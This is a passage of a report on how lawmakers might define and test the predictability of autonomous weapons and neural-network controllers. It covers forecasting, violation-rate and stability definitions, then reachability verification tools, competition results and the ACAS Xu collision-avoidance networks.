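|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, if F includes killing a civilian | Depends on who walks there | Mechanism yes, victim no | Yes, except near the trigger weight |
| Controller that picks at random among safe actions | Yes | Yes | Safety yes, path no | No |
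| Chess engine playing an amateur | No, if F includes failing to win | Yes | Result yes, moves no | No |
| Chaotic pendulum in a closed box | Yes | Yes | Staying inside yes, position no | Not for any useful L |
| Drone that strikes every bus | No, if F includes striking a bus | No, if buses are common in D | Yes | Yes, except for objects that barely resemble a bus |

Landmines count as autonomous weapons under the most widely used definition, as Lundgren and Wood note. Their mechanism is simple, since a mine explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it. The ICRC rates a typical mine as potentially very reliable and very predictable in its process, but very unpredictable in its consequences, because nobody knows who will step on it or when.

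Zhou and colleagues help explain how both can be true with the example of a classifier that gives every object the same label. Anyone can predict its next answer, but a forecaster would have to learn to classify the objects to predict when that answer will be wrong. A mine in effect labels everyone heavy enough to set it off as an enemy. To predict its mistakes, someone would have to know in advance which of the people who will cross that ground are soldiers. The mine also does well on the stability definition, because it responds the same way to a soldier and a farmer of the same weight, even though the difference between them is what matters most in law.

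The random controller gives the opposite results. A delivery drone might flip a coin to decide whether to pass a tree on the left or the right, keeping ten metres away on either side. Its reachable set includes both routes and avoids the tree. But nobody can forecast the route better than chance, and the drone fails the stability definition for every value of L, because two identical readings can produce different commands.

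Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism". The word "uncontrolled" matters because a ban on randomness would protect nobody if the designers had confined every random choice to safe actions. Such a ban could even do harm, since an aircraft that weaves at random is harder for an enemy to shoot down. The forecasting definition names the observer, so a rule based on it could require that the operator can predict where the aircraft will end up without requiring that the enemy can.

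Whether the chess engine is predictable depends on what people are trying to predict. An amateur can't forecast its moves, since she would need to play about as well as it does, but she can forecast with great confidence that she will lose. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend forecasting outcomes, such as performance or safety, because people often use AI to get results they couldn't have produced themselves. The chess example also shows how the two definitions that depend on a forbidden set differ. The reachability definition covers every legal reply, including a perfect game that the amateur might play by luck, while the violation-rate definition covers the replies that amateurs usually make. A weapon's opponent is an enemy trying to find the one reply that works, so a low violation rate against typical opponents may be poor evidence.

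The pendulum has two rods joined end to end, and its motion involves no randomness. Suppose an error in its measured angle grows tenfold every second. If an observer knows the starting angle to a millionth of a degree, the error reaches 100 degrees after eight seconds and the forecast is worthless. An instrument a thousand times more precise would add only three seconds. But if every wall of the box is farther from the pivot than the combined length of the rods, it is easy to predict that the pendulum will never hit one. A law that banned chaotic motion would ban this harmless object, while a law that put only the space outside the box in the forbidden set would allow it without requiring anyone to forecast the swing.

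The drone that strikes every bus is the worst machine of the five, but it does well on the forecasting definition. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this general problem. Under their formula, a system that always produces the worst possible result has an unpredictability of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem in its tests of software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as managing databases. It scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while an agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1.

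Rabanser and colleagues address this by measuring safety separately, using the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the listed constraints and the severity of any breaches. They leave safety out of their overall average so that good ordinary behaviour can't hide a rare catastrophe. The reachability and violation-rate definitions rule out the drone only because someone put buses in the forbidden set. They are really definitions of safety relative to a specification, so if a lawmaker left buses out of it, a drone that destroys buses would be certified.

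### What the lawmaker has to supply

All four definitions can be measured for at least some systems, but each measurement depends on choices that engineers have no authority to make. *The Black Box, Unlocked* recommended standardised metrics for grading predictability, according to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. Standard metrics would help, but a single grade would hide those choices.

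The reachability definition requires the lawmaker to specify a set of forbidden states, along with the starting states, disturbances and duration. The forbidden states have to be defined by measurable quantities such as distance, so this definition suits rules about where a machine may go better than rules about whom it may attack.

The violation-rate definition also needs a specification, but the distribution of situations is harder to supply. A maker who chooses the distribution can dilute dangerous situations with easy ones, as the figures for open roads and bus streets show. The lawmaker can prevent this by naming several conditions and applying ε to each separately. If ε is 1%, the drone in that example would meet the limit over open road, where its violation rate is 0.1%, but exceed it over streets with buses, where the rate is 10%. The law could then permit the drone over open road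 but not over streets with buses.

To apply the forecasting definition, the lawmaker must name an observer. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, show how much this choice matters, though they studied language models that write out their reasoning, not drones. They ran a model ten times on each question to measure how often it gave the same answer, then trained forecasters to estimate that consistency from the text of a single run. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. To do this well, the forecasters had to start from a copy of the target model's weights. An inspector without the weights could therefore find a system unpredictable when its maker does not.

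The law could define predictability by what the actual operator can foresee, or by what anyone could foresee with the best available method. For liability, Zhou and colleagues favour the broader standard and would ask whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. That makes sense when a court is deciding whether a company should have foreseen the harm. It is a poor test for permission to launch, because the operator can't use a forecast that exists only in the maker's laboratory. Zhou and colleagues also report that the difficulty people see in a question is a good guide to whether a language model will answer it correctly, but that in practice people don't use this guide well when looking for the model's errors.

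A third candidate for the forecaster is the agent itself. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results, which takes little work and can help a user decide when to step in. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a system trained both to do a task and to forecast its own success has conflicting goals. A regulator would have reason to prefer a separate forecaster.

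The lawmaker must also choose a baseline, because when failures are rare, a forecast can score well without identifying which flights will fail. An operator who knows only that the drone succeeds on 98% of flights can say "98%" every time and get a Brier score of about 0.02. An operator who knows that the drone fails exactly when a bus is in view, and who can see the street, scores 0. A limit of 0.05 would pass them both. A better test would compare each operator's error with the error from quoting the average, so that an operator who only repeats the average gets no credit.

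The stability definition requires a way to measure how far apart two inputs are, and there is no obvious one for camera images. A passing cloud may change the brightness of pixels more than a child stepping into the picture. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem for software agents by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the fields in a database, and recording how much of the original success rate remains. Testers could do the same for a drone with a list of harmless changes in light, angle and paint. But they would learn only whether its behaviour is stable, and the mine and the bus-striking drone are both stable. A treaty could therefore use stability as supporting evidence but not as the threshold.

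Lawmakers can use more than one definition. Zhou and colleagues propose finding a system's "validity envelope", the largest part of its operating conditions in which its expected performance is above one limit and the forecasters' error is below another. In a case they describe, a small forecasting model predicted when versions of the language model GPT-3 would fail at a data-cleaning task. Rejecting the instances with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. For the drone at the fuel depot, the performance limit would exclude streets where it reliably strikes buses, and the forecasting limit would exclude streets where nobody can predict what it will strike. The operator could release it only in the remaining places.

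## Can reachability analysis bound what a neural controller will do?

Reachability analysis can prove that a small neural controller will keep a machine out of a forbidden region, but the proof applies only to a mathematical model of that machine. In the yearly public comparison of tools for this analysis, the networks have no more than a thousand neurons and the longest proof covers twenty seconds of motion. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that a machine is unsafe, so a law based on this method must specify how to treat a machine with neither a proof nor a known failure.

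### From a starting set to a verdict

An engineer who simulates the fuel-depot drone picks one launch point and one pattern of wind, and computes one flight. Reachability analysis covers every permitted launch point and wind at once, because it computes with sets of states. Suppose the drone's controller issues a new command every tenth of a second and holds it until the next. The analysis then runs as follows:

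1. The engineer fixes the starting set, such as every position in a ten-metre square and every speed between 14 and 16 metres per second, along with the range of gusts.
2. A program computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the set. It might find that the commanded turn always lies between two and five degrees to the left.
3. The program applies the equations of motion to every state in the set, every command within the bounds and every permitted gust. The result is a new set that contains every state the drone could be in a tenth of a second later. A wider set covers the moments in between, since the drone could clip the corner of a forbidden area between two commands.
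4. The new set replaces the starting set, and the program repeats the second and third steps until the time runs out.
5. The program checks whether any of the sets overlaps the forbidden set.

In symbols, with π for the controller, f for the motion over one interval and a hat for an over-approximation, the program looks for sets that satisfy

X̂₀ ⊇ X₀

X̂ₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ X̂ₖ, w ∈ W }

X̂ₖ ∩ F = ∅ for every k up to T.

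Because every computed set is an over-approximation, the method is sound: it never reports a system as safe when the system is unsafe within the mathematical model. An overlap with the forbidden set is inconclusive, however, so a tool can return three verdicts: proved, disproved or unknown. To disprove a specification, the tool must produce a specific flight that violates it.

An over-approximation includes states the system cannot reach, and these accumulate because each set is computed from the previous one. A twenty-minute mission at ten commands a second requires 12,000 rounds of this computation. Sometimes the analysis can stop early. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) accept a proof as holding for unlimited time once the newest set lies inside the previous one, because every later set must then lie inside that previous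 set too.

### A safe system that fails the check

A system with one variable is enough to show how a proof can fail. Let x be the drone's distance in metres to the right of its planned track, with negative values to the left. A wall stands to the left, so x below −0.5 is forbidden. The drone starts somewhere in [1, 2], and at each step the controller outputs a correction

u = −0.5 · max(0, x)

which makes the next state x + u. The function max(0, x) is known as a ReLU. It replaces negative numbers with zero, and many networks apply it in every unit, so this controller is in effect a network with a single unit.

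Each correction halves x while x is positive, so a drone that starts in [1, 2] moves to [0.5, 1] and then to [0.25, 0.5]. It never gets near the wall.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with sets, gives wider bounds than necessary because it treats x and u as unrelated and so includes combinations that can't happen. If x lies in [1, 2], then u lies in [−1, −0.5]. To bound x + u, the program adds the two lowest values and the two highest, which gives [1 − 1, 2 − 0.5] = [0, 1.5]. But the lowest x and the lowest u never occur together, because the controller outputs −1 only when x is 2. In the next round, x in [0, 1.5] gives u in [−0.75, 0], and the bound on the sum widens to [−0.75, 1.5].

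| Step | True set | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [0.125, 0.25] |

At step two the interval bounds overlap the forbidden region, so the system fails the check even though it is safe. The bounds get worse with more steps. By step ten they reach −6.75, while the true set has shrunk to between one and two millimetres from the track.

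Linear bounds solve the problem by writing the control u and each later state in terms of the starting state x₀. Since x₀ is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and u is exactly −0.5x₀. The next state is x₀ − 0.5x₀ = 0.5x₀, and the one after that is 0.25x₀. For x₀ in [1, 2], these formulas give the true sets.

### What each kind of bound keeps track of

Intervals record only the lowest and highest value of each variable. With two or more variables they form an upright box, which fits badly around a set that turns. If a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the square's area. A program that redraws the box after every 45-degree turn multiplies the area by 256 over a full circle, even though the true square is back where it started. Intervals take very little computation, though, and may be good enough for short, gentle motions.

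The CROWN family of methods bounds every quantity above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs. In the worked example the two bounds coincide, because the ReLU is a straight line as long as x stays positive. If x could lie anywhere in [−1, 1], the ReLU would bend at x = 0. The tightest straight line above it runs from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so at x = 0 it allows an output of 0.5 when the true output is 0. Every unit whose input could be either negative or positive adds an error of this sort.

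A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of directions in which the state can vary, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1. In the example, the starting set is x = 1.5 + 0.5ξ, where ξ is the unknown, and the correction is u = −0.75 − 0.25ξ. Because both expressions contain the same ξ, their sum is 0.75 + 0.25ξ, which is the true set [0.5, 1]. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the program approximates the ReLU with a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the unknowns, so they can describe sets with curved edges.

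Taylor models are most useful for the physical motion. They describe each variable by a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that is certain to contain the remaining error. For example, a drone's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. For headings within half a radian (about 29 degrees) of straight ahead, x − x³/6 matches the sine to within 0.0003. The polynomial therefore captures nearly all of the relationship between heading and sideways speed, and the interval covers only the small remaining error.

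Tool builders mix these methods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the motion. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the motion, while JuliaReach pairs Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth, immrax, combines interval methods with CROWN's linear bounds and can also propagate many-sided shapes called polytopes.

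### Why no tool can always give an answer

Engineers can remove the error at a ReLU's bend by treating the two sides as separate cases, since the function is a straight line on each. But a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. One of the robot controllers in the competition has 128 units, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations for a single command. Some methods avoid trying every combination, but verifying neural networks is an NP-complete problem, as Sasaki and colleagues note. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

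This describes the worst case, and real controllers are often much easier to verify. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found that only seven of a car controller's 500 ReLU units could switch between active and inactive within the sets they first computed. Seven units allow at most 128 combinations. A regulator therefore can't tell from a network's size how hard it will be to verify.

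Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a drone changes from cruising to diving. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. This is because such a system can imitate a computer, with its switches acting as program steps, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever reach a given line. It may still be possible to compute an answer for a particular system. If the motion is linear, the network uses ReLUs and the number of steps is fixed, an exact answer can always be computed in principle, though it may take too long.

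Some safe systems will therefore always get the verdict "unknown". A law that banned every machine without a proof would ban the drone in the worked example whenever the assessor used interval arithmetic. The method is better suited to a law under which a proof is enough to meet the threshold and a maker who can't get one must supply other evidence.

### What the tools can prove today

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. Its category for neural controllers began in 2019 with three tools and five problems (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*). By 2025 it had five tools and 12 problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The 2026 edition had four tools and the same 12 problems, on the same hardware.

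The table gives a selection of the 2026 results. "Network" refers to the hidden layers, which lie between a network's inputs and its outputs.

| Task | State variables | Network | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | Four proofs, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car drives to a goal | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Three proofs, 7 to 11 s |
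| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two proofs, 135 and 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Four proofs, 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor rises to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two proofs, 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Airplane stays level and on course | 12 | Layers of 100, 100 and 20 | 2 s | Three disproofs, 2 to 7 s |
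| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No proof |

Several of the problems come in more than one version, with different controllers or starting conditions. CORA, the tool with the widest coverage, attempted 23 versions, proving 14, disproving seven and leaving two undecided. One of the 14 proofs covers a smaller starting set than the problem specified. Across all four tools, ten of the 12 problems got a definite answer in every version attempted. The exceptions were the docking spacecraft and a cart that balances a pole.

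The number of state variables doesn't explain these failures. The spacecraft has only four and moves in a simple way, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to that nonlinear specification. The pole-balancing cart also has four. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the over-approximation can grow over 500 rounds in ten seconds of motion. CORA found a proof only after its developers cut the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width. A rule that exempted or excluded machines by their number of state variables or the size of their networks would be a poor guide to which ones engineers can verify.

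The quadrotor is the problem closest to the drone in this report's examples. CORA proved that the quadrotor would reach its target height from any starting position within 0.4 metres of the centre in each direction, with a similar spread of speeds. CROWN-Reach proved the same result by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces and processing them in parallel, which took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove it, although its simulations suggested that the controller was correct. The proof succeeded only when JuliaReach's developers narrowed the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundredfold, which left a trillionth of the starting set's original volume.

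Sound tools should never contradict each other about the same model, but as the quadrotor shows, one may find a proof where another doesn't. A treaty that named a single tool would make a drone's legality depend on that tool's weaknesses. A better treaty would accept a proof from any tool that an independent body had judged sound. An assessor with a weaker tool could then report "unknown" without overturning another assessor's proof.

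The two robot controllers differ only in their training. The developers trained the robust one on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on the robust one. Developers can therefore make a controller much easier to verify by changing how they train it, and they would have more reason to do so if the law rewarded them for a proof.

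Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. JuliaReach cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the tools solved essentially the same problems. Those problems are also far smaller than the task of flying to a fuel depot. A proof for a twenty-minute mission would have to cover a period 60 times as long as any proof in the competition covers, unless engineers can find a set of states that the drone never leaves.

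Three of the 2026 tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. The fourth, immrax, disproved this. All four analyzed the same network and pendulum, but immrax models the controller as acting continuously, while the others model it as acting every 0.05 seconds, a difference that a lawyer could easily miss. Each result is correct for its own model. A certificate therefore has to name the model it applies to, and errors in that model or in the sensors can still make its guarantee fail.

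### Splitting the problem and working backwards

When bounds are too loose, engineers can divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. In the worked example, interval arithmetic fails on [1, 2] at step two. Starting from [1, 1.5], it gives [−0.25, 0.875] at step two, and starting from [1.5, 2], it gives [−0.125, 1]. Both intervals stay clear of the wall, so the proof now succeeds at step two for all of [1, 2]. The proof for the first half fails at step three, however, so a longer proof needs more pieces. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of variables, because halving every variable's range produces two pieces with one variable and 4,096 with 12.

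*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, a method designed to split only where it helps. CLIPPER treats the network and the motion over all the time steps as one calculation and runs linear bounds through it. By default, it encloses the possible states in a new box at each step, as interval arithmetic does. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER traces the bounds back through earlier steps to recover the relationships that the boxes discarded. If that isn't enough, it estimates which split would tighten the result most, choosing among splits of the starting set, a neuron's range or the state at an intermediate step. On two test problems, splitting intermediate states as well as the starting set made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter for the same number of pieces.

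The September 2026 paper tests CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the competition's problems. Four of the 12 specifications don't hold, so the task for those was to compute the reachable set rather than find a proof. CLIPPER completed ten instances, including proofs for six of the eight specifications that do hold. CORA completed eight and immrax seven. CROWN-Reach completed four, as did two older tools that turn the network and the motion into one large optimisation problem.

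CLIPPER was much faster than those older tools. On the simple car it took 79 seconds, while they took 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CORA took only 13 seconds on the car and also beat CLIPPER on both robot controllers. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably because these vehicles turn, while CLIPPER reports its results as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

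These figures aren't directly comparable with the competition's because the CLIPPER tests replace smooth motion with jumps from one time step to the next, which can change whether a controller meets its specification. For example, all four competition tools proved that two controllers would bring a moving cart to its goal, but neither controller meets that specification in the version with half-second jumps.

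CLIPPER's most ambitious test involved a car that must use camera images to brake for a stopped obstacle, with an image-generating network standing in for the camera. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to fail. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with a simple argument about how quickly drag alone slows the car. More than a quarter of all the cells remained undecided, even though the system has only two state variables.

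Another way to limit the growth of the sets, used by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, is to compute forward from the starting set for most of the mission and backward from the forbidden set for the last few steps. The backward calculation over-approximates the states from which the system might enter the forbidden set in the remaining time. If the forward sets avoid the forbidden set and the last of them also avoids the backward sets, the system is safe for the whole mission.

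The worked example shows why this can help. If x is negative, the controller does nothing and x stays where it is, while a positive x stays positive. So the only states that lead to x below −0.5 are those already there, however many steps back the calculation goes. After one forward step, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5], which doesn't overlap that region. This proves the system safe for any number of steps, even though interval arithmetic on its own failed at step two.

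To show that a machine will reach a goal, the backward calculation must instead err on the side of leaving states out. Including even one state from which the machine might not reach the goal could allow a false proof. Excluding such states requires extra checks and more time.

FABRIC's combination of forward and backward analysis sped up some proofs and slowed others. On an easy cart problem, forward analysis alone took two to three seconds and the combination took six to 17. On the simple car with a 1,000-neuron controller, the combination cut the time to prove that the car avoids a forbidden region from 49 minutes to seven. Most of that proof was still ordinary forward analysis, which covered 47 steps, while backward analysis covered three. For a rotating body with six state variables, the combination was about 1.7 times faster at proving avoidance but slower at proving arrival.

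### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A controller that receives an "unknown" verdict might still be safe. Its maker can retrain it, but retraining changes the whole network and can introduce new failures. Blocking the last command before a violation is often too late. For example, a car that is already going too fast to stop has no safe command left, so the correction has to come several steps earlier.

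ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses the failed proof to locate the correction. It runs the reachability analysis forward until it can't show that some set is safe. It then searches for a different command that would keep every state in that set safe. If there is none, it moves back one step and searches for commands that stay safe for one step longer. Once it has found compatible corrections, it changes the controller only in those places and resumes the analysis. If it finishes with a repaired controller, the final analysis proves that the controller is safe in the model. It may also return "unknown".

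This works because these unusual controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give the same command everywhere within a cell. Engineers can train them much as they train other networks, but the result is equivalent to a digital circuit, and they can repair it by replacing the command in one cell without affecting any other. Engineers cannot edit an ordinary network this way because its responses share the same weights.

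Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In the first, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that they would never hit the car ahead, however long they drove. This took about 19 seconds when the program was told only that collisions were forbidden, and about two seconds when it was also given the combinations of speed and distance from which a collision was unavoidable. The average reward, which measures how well the controllers drive, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers instead fine-tuned ordinary networks with an existing method that was also given only the forbidden states, none of the networks avoided every collision in simulation.

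In the second task, spacecraft docking, ReachECO certified three controllers all the way to docking. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. The competition's tools had failed on this task, but they had been applied to an ordinary network with 512 hidden units. The difference suggests that makers who need a proof may do better to choose a controller that is easy to analyse than to wait for stronger tools.

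The third task, steering a small car past an obstacle, is the most instructive for a legal test. The controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs had almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the over-approximation included states that the car could never reach.

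Uncertainty about whether the fault was real matters little to a regulator deciding whether to approve the repaired car. If the fault was real, the repair removed it, and if not, the maker changed a few commands that the car would hardly ever have used. The uncertainty matters much more to a court deciding whether the original car was defective, because the failed proof is not evidence that the car could have hit anything. The method is also limited to small problems. The three tasks have two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to more as the most important challenge ahead.

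## What does a proof about a neural network leave unproved?

A machine steered by a neural network can be unsafe even when a proof about the network is correct. The proof covers either the network alone or the network together with a simplified model of the physics, so someone must separately show that the real machine behaves like the model. The programs that produce these proofs also have bugs, and they often stop without proving or disproving the property being checked. Researchers have encountered many of these problems in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They first verified the system's neural networks in 2017.

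### Ten properties of 45 small networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics could hold it. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. It uses the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, to score five options: carry on, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

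Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give a wrong answer on inputs between those tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that covers every input in a region, and used it to check ten properties. One property was that a network must not advise carrying on when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The method proved this for all 42 networks checked, in just under eight hours. Another property failed on 35 networks, though the researchers later judged those failures acceptable. A check of a third property found an input on which a network contradicted the original table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Five checks ran out of time.

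Each of these properties concerns one answer from one network, but whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on when the advice comes, how fast they fly and what the networks advise next. Suppose the drone flies at 200 feet per second towards an intruder 2,400 feet away that is approaching at 1,000 feet per second. The network advises the sharpest turn, which satisfies the property. But the aircraft meet in two seconds, and in that time the drone turns six degrees and moves about 21 feet sideways. Passing within 500 feet at the same height counts as a near mid-air collision, so the turn does not prevent one.

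### The same networks in flight

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the ACAS Xu networks would prevent a collision from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found that no such proof is possible for the early version it studied, because the aircraft collide from some starting positions.

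Bak and Tran's assumptions favoured the system. They assumed that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the drone's sensors were perfect, and the drone carried out each instruction at once and exactly. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each network had a finite number of possible inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,000 feet apart, outside the system's range. The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When they reran the encounters from those starting positions with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

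In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder coming up from behind when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider that jump a strong candidate for the cause. Engineers could check each piece of advice separately and miss a fault that comes from the order in which the advice is given.

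A proof did succeed for a narrower operating domain, with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour). It took 32 minutes and covers only the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had earlier reported closed-loop proofs for two simpler systems modelled on early ACAS systems. According to Bak and Tran, one analysis of the horizontal version held both aircraft's speeds fixed and still took 227 hours of processor time.

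### Whose physics does the proof describe?

A proof that a drone avoids collisions under favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors and instant responses, wouldn't cover an intruder that turns or a drone that responds two seconds late. A regulator should therefore ask what disturbances the proof allows for. This matters less for a disproof, because if the drone collides even under those assumptions, there is little reason to trust it without them.

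Sometimes the physics in the model is itself a trained network. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, mostly without the repeated steps of a closed loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 80 queries about whether a quadrotor's controller is stable. Each query is a check of whether one network has one property. To make the queries easier for the tools, the researchers who set them replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate those equations. Two tools settled all 80, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. The 68 proofs are about the approximation, and only measurements can show how far a real quadrotor departs from it.

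### Nobody can write down what a civilian looks like

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "an intruder directly ahead" with a few inequalities. The drone at the fuel depot has a camera, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a civilian. Anyone who had one would already have a perfect recogniser and wouldn't need to train a network. The lack of a formula is a greater difficulty than the number of possible images. Even a colour image 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are about 10^7398 such images, but a simple condition like "at least 200 metres from the hospital" covers infinitely many positions. Manganaris and colleagues begin removing the ambiguity from "behaves as desired" with a formal model of the system, and for camera images that model would have to connect pixels to people.

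Researchers start from a picture with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. In one set of queries from the VNN-COMP competition, each colour value in an image may change by up to one part in 255. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of the 200 queries. But the two networks involved classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so a network whose answer is proved stable around one picture can still be wrong about another.

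Stronger tools won't fix this by themselves. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far larger than any flight controller in this report, but those queries were only about changes to the pixels of given pictures, in some cases a single pixel.

Two other kinds of specification are more realistic. One lets the camera move instead of letting the pixels vary freely. In the competition's example, the camera turns by 0.00025 degrees or shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

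The other uses an image-generating network in place of the camera, as in the test of the braking car described earlier. The engineer can then specify meaningful quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and the proof covers every picture the generator can produce from them, but no others. If the generator learned only from empty roads and parked cars, a proof of safe braking would not cover a child stepping off the kerb.

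A proof about pixels could show that the drone will not classify a slightly brighter picture of one particular bus as a fuel tank, but it would not cover the same bus seen from the other side.

### Assuming a limit on the camera's error

Engineers can avoid specifying images if the camera's only job is to estimate a measurable quantity. They assume a limit on the estimate's error, then prove that the machine stays safe for any error within that limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to an aircraft taxiing at five metres per second. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. A simple formula then steers the aircraft, which must stay within ten metres of the line.

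The method divides the possible positions and headings into a grid and computes the states from which the worst sequence of errors could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. An aircraft that starts in any other state will stay on the runway for that time, provided the errors stay within the assumed limit. The method avoids much of the overestimation that builds up when a program passes boxes of possible states from one step to the next. In a comparison on a simulated rover, the region that an older set-based tool marked as dangerous was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one this method marked.

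Lin and colleagues chose the limit by measuring the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. The aircraft was provably safe with limits wide enough to contain 99.68% of those errors. The proof failed when the limits were widened to contain 99.7%, and the method found a sequence of errors that could take the aircraft off the runway. With other settings of the steering formula, the aircraft remained safe at 99.7%.

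This helps the designers work out how accurate the camera must be and which settings tolerate more error. But the errors on about one test image in 300 fall outside the limit. If the camera took ten pictures a second for 20 seconds, and the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one error outside the limit. The aircraft would probably stay on the runway, because a single bad estimate has only a brief effect, but the proof would no longer apply. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because consecutive pictures look alike. Large errors may therefore come in runs, and a long run in the same direction is more dangerous than a few scattered errors.

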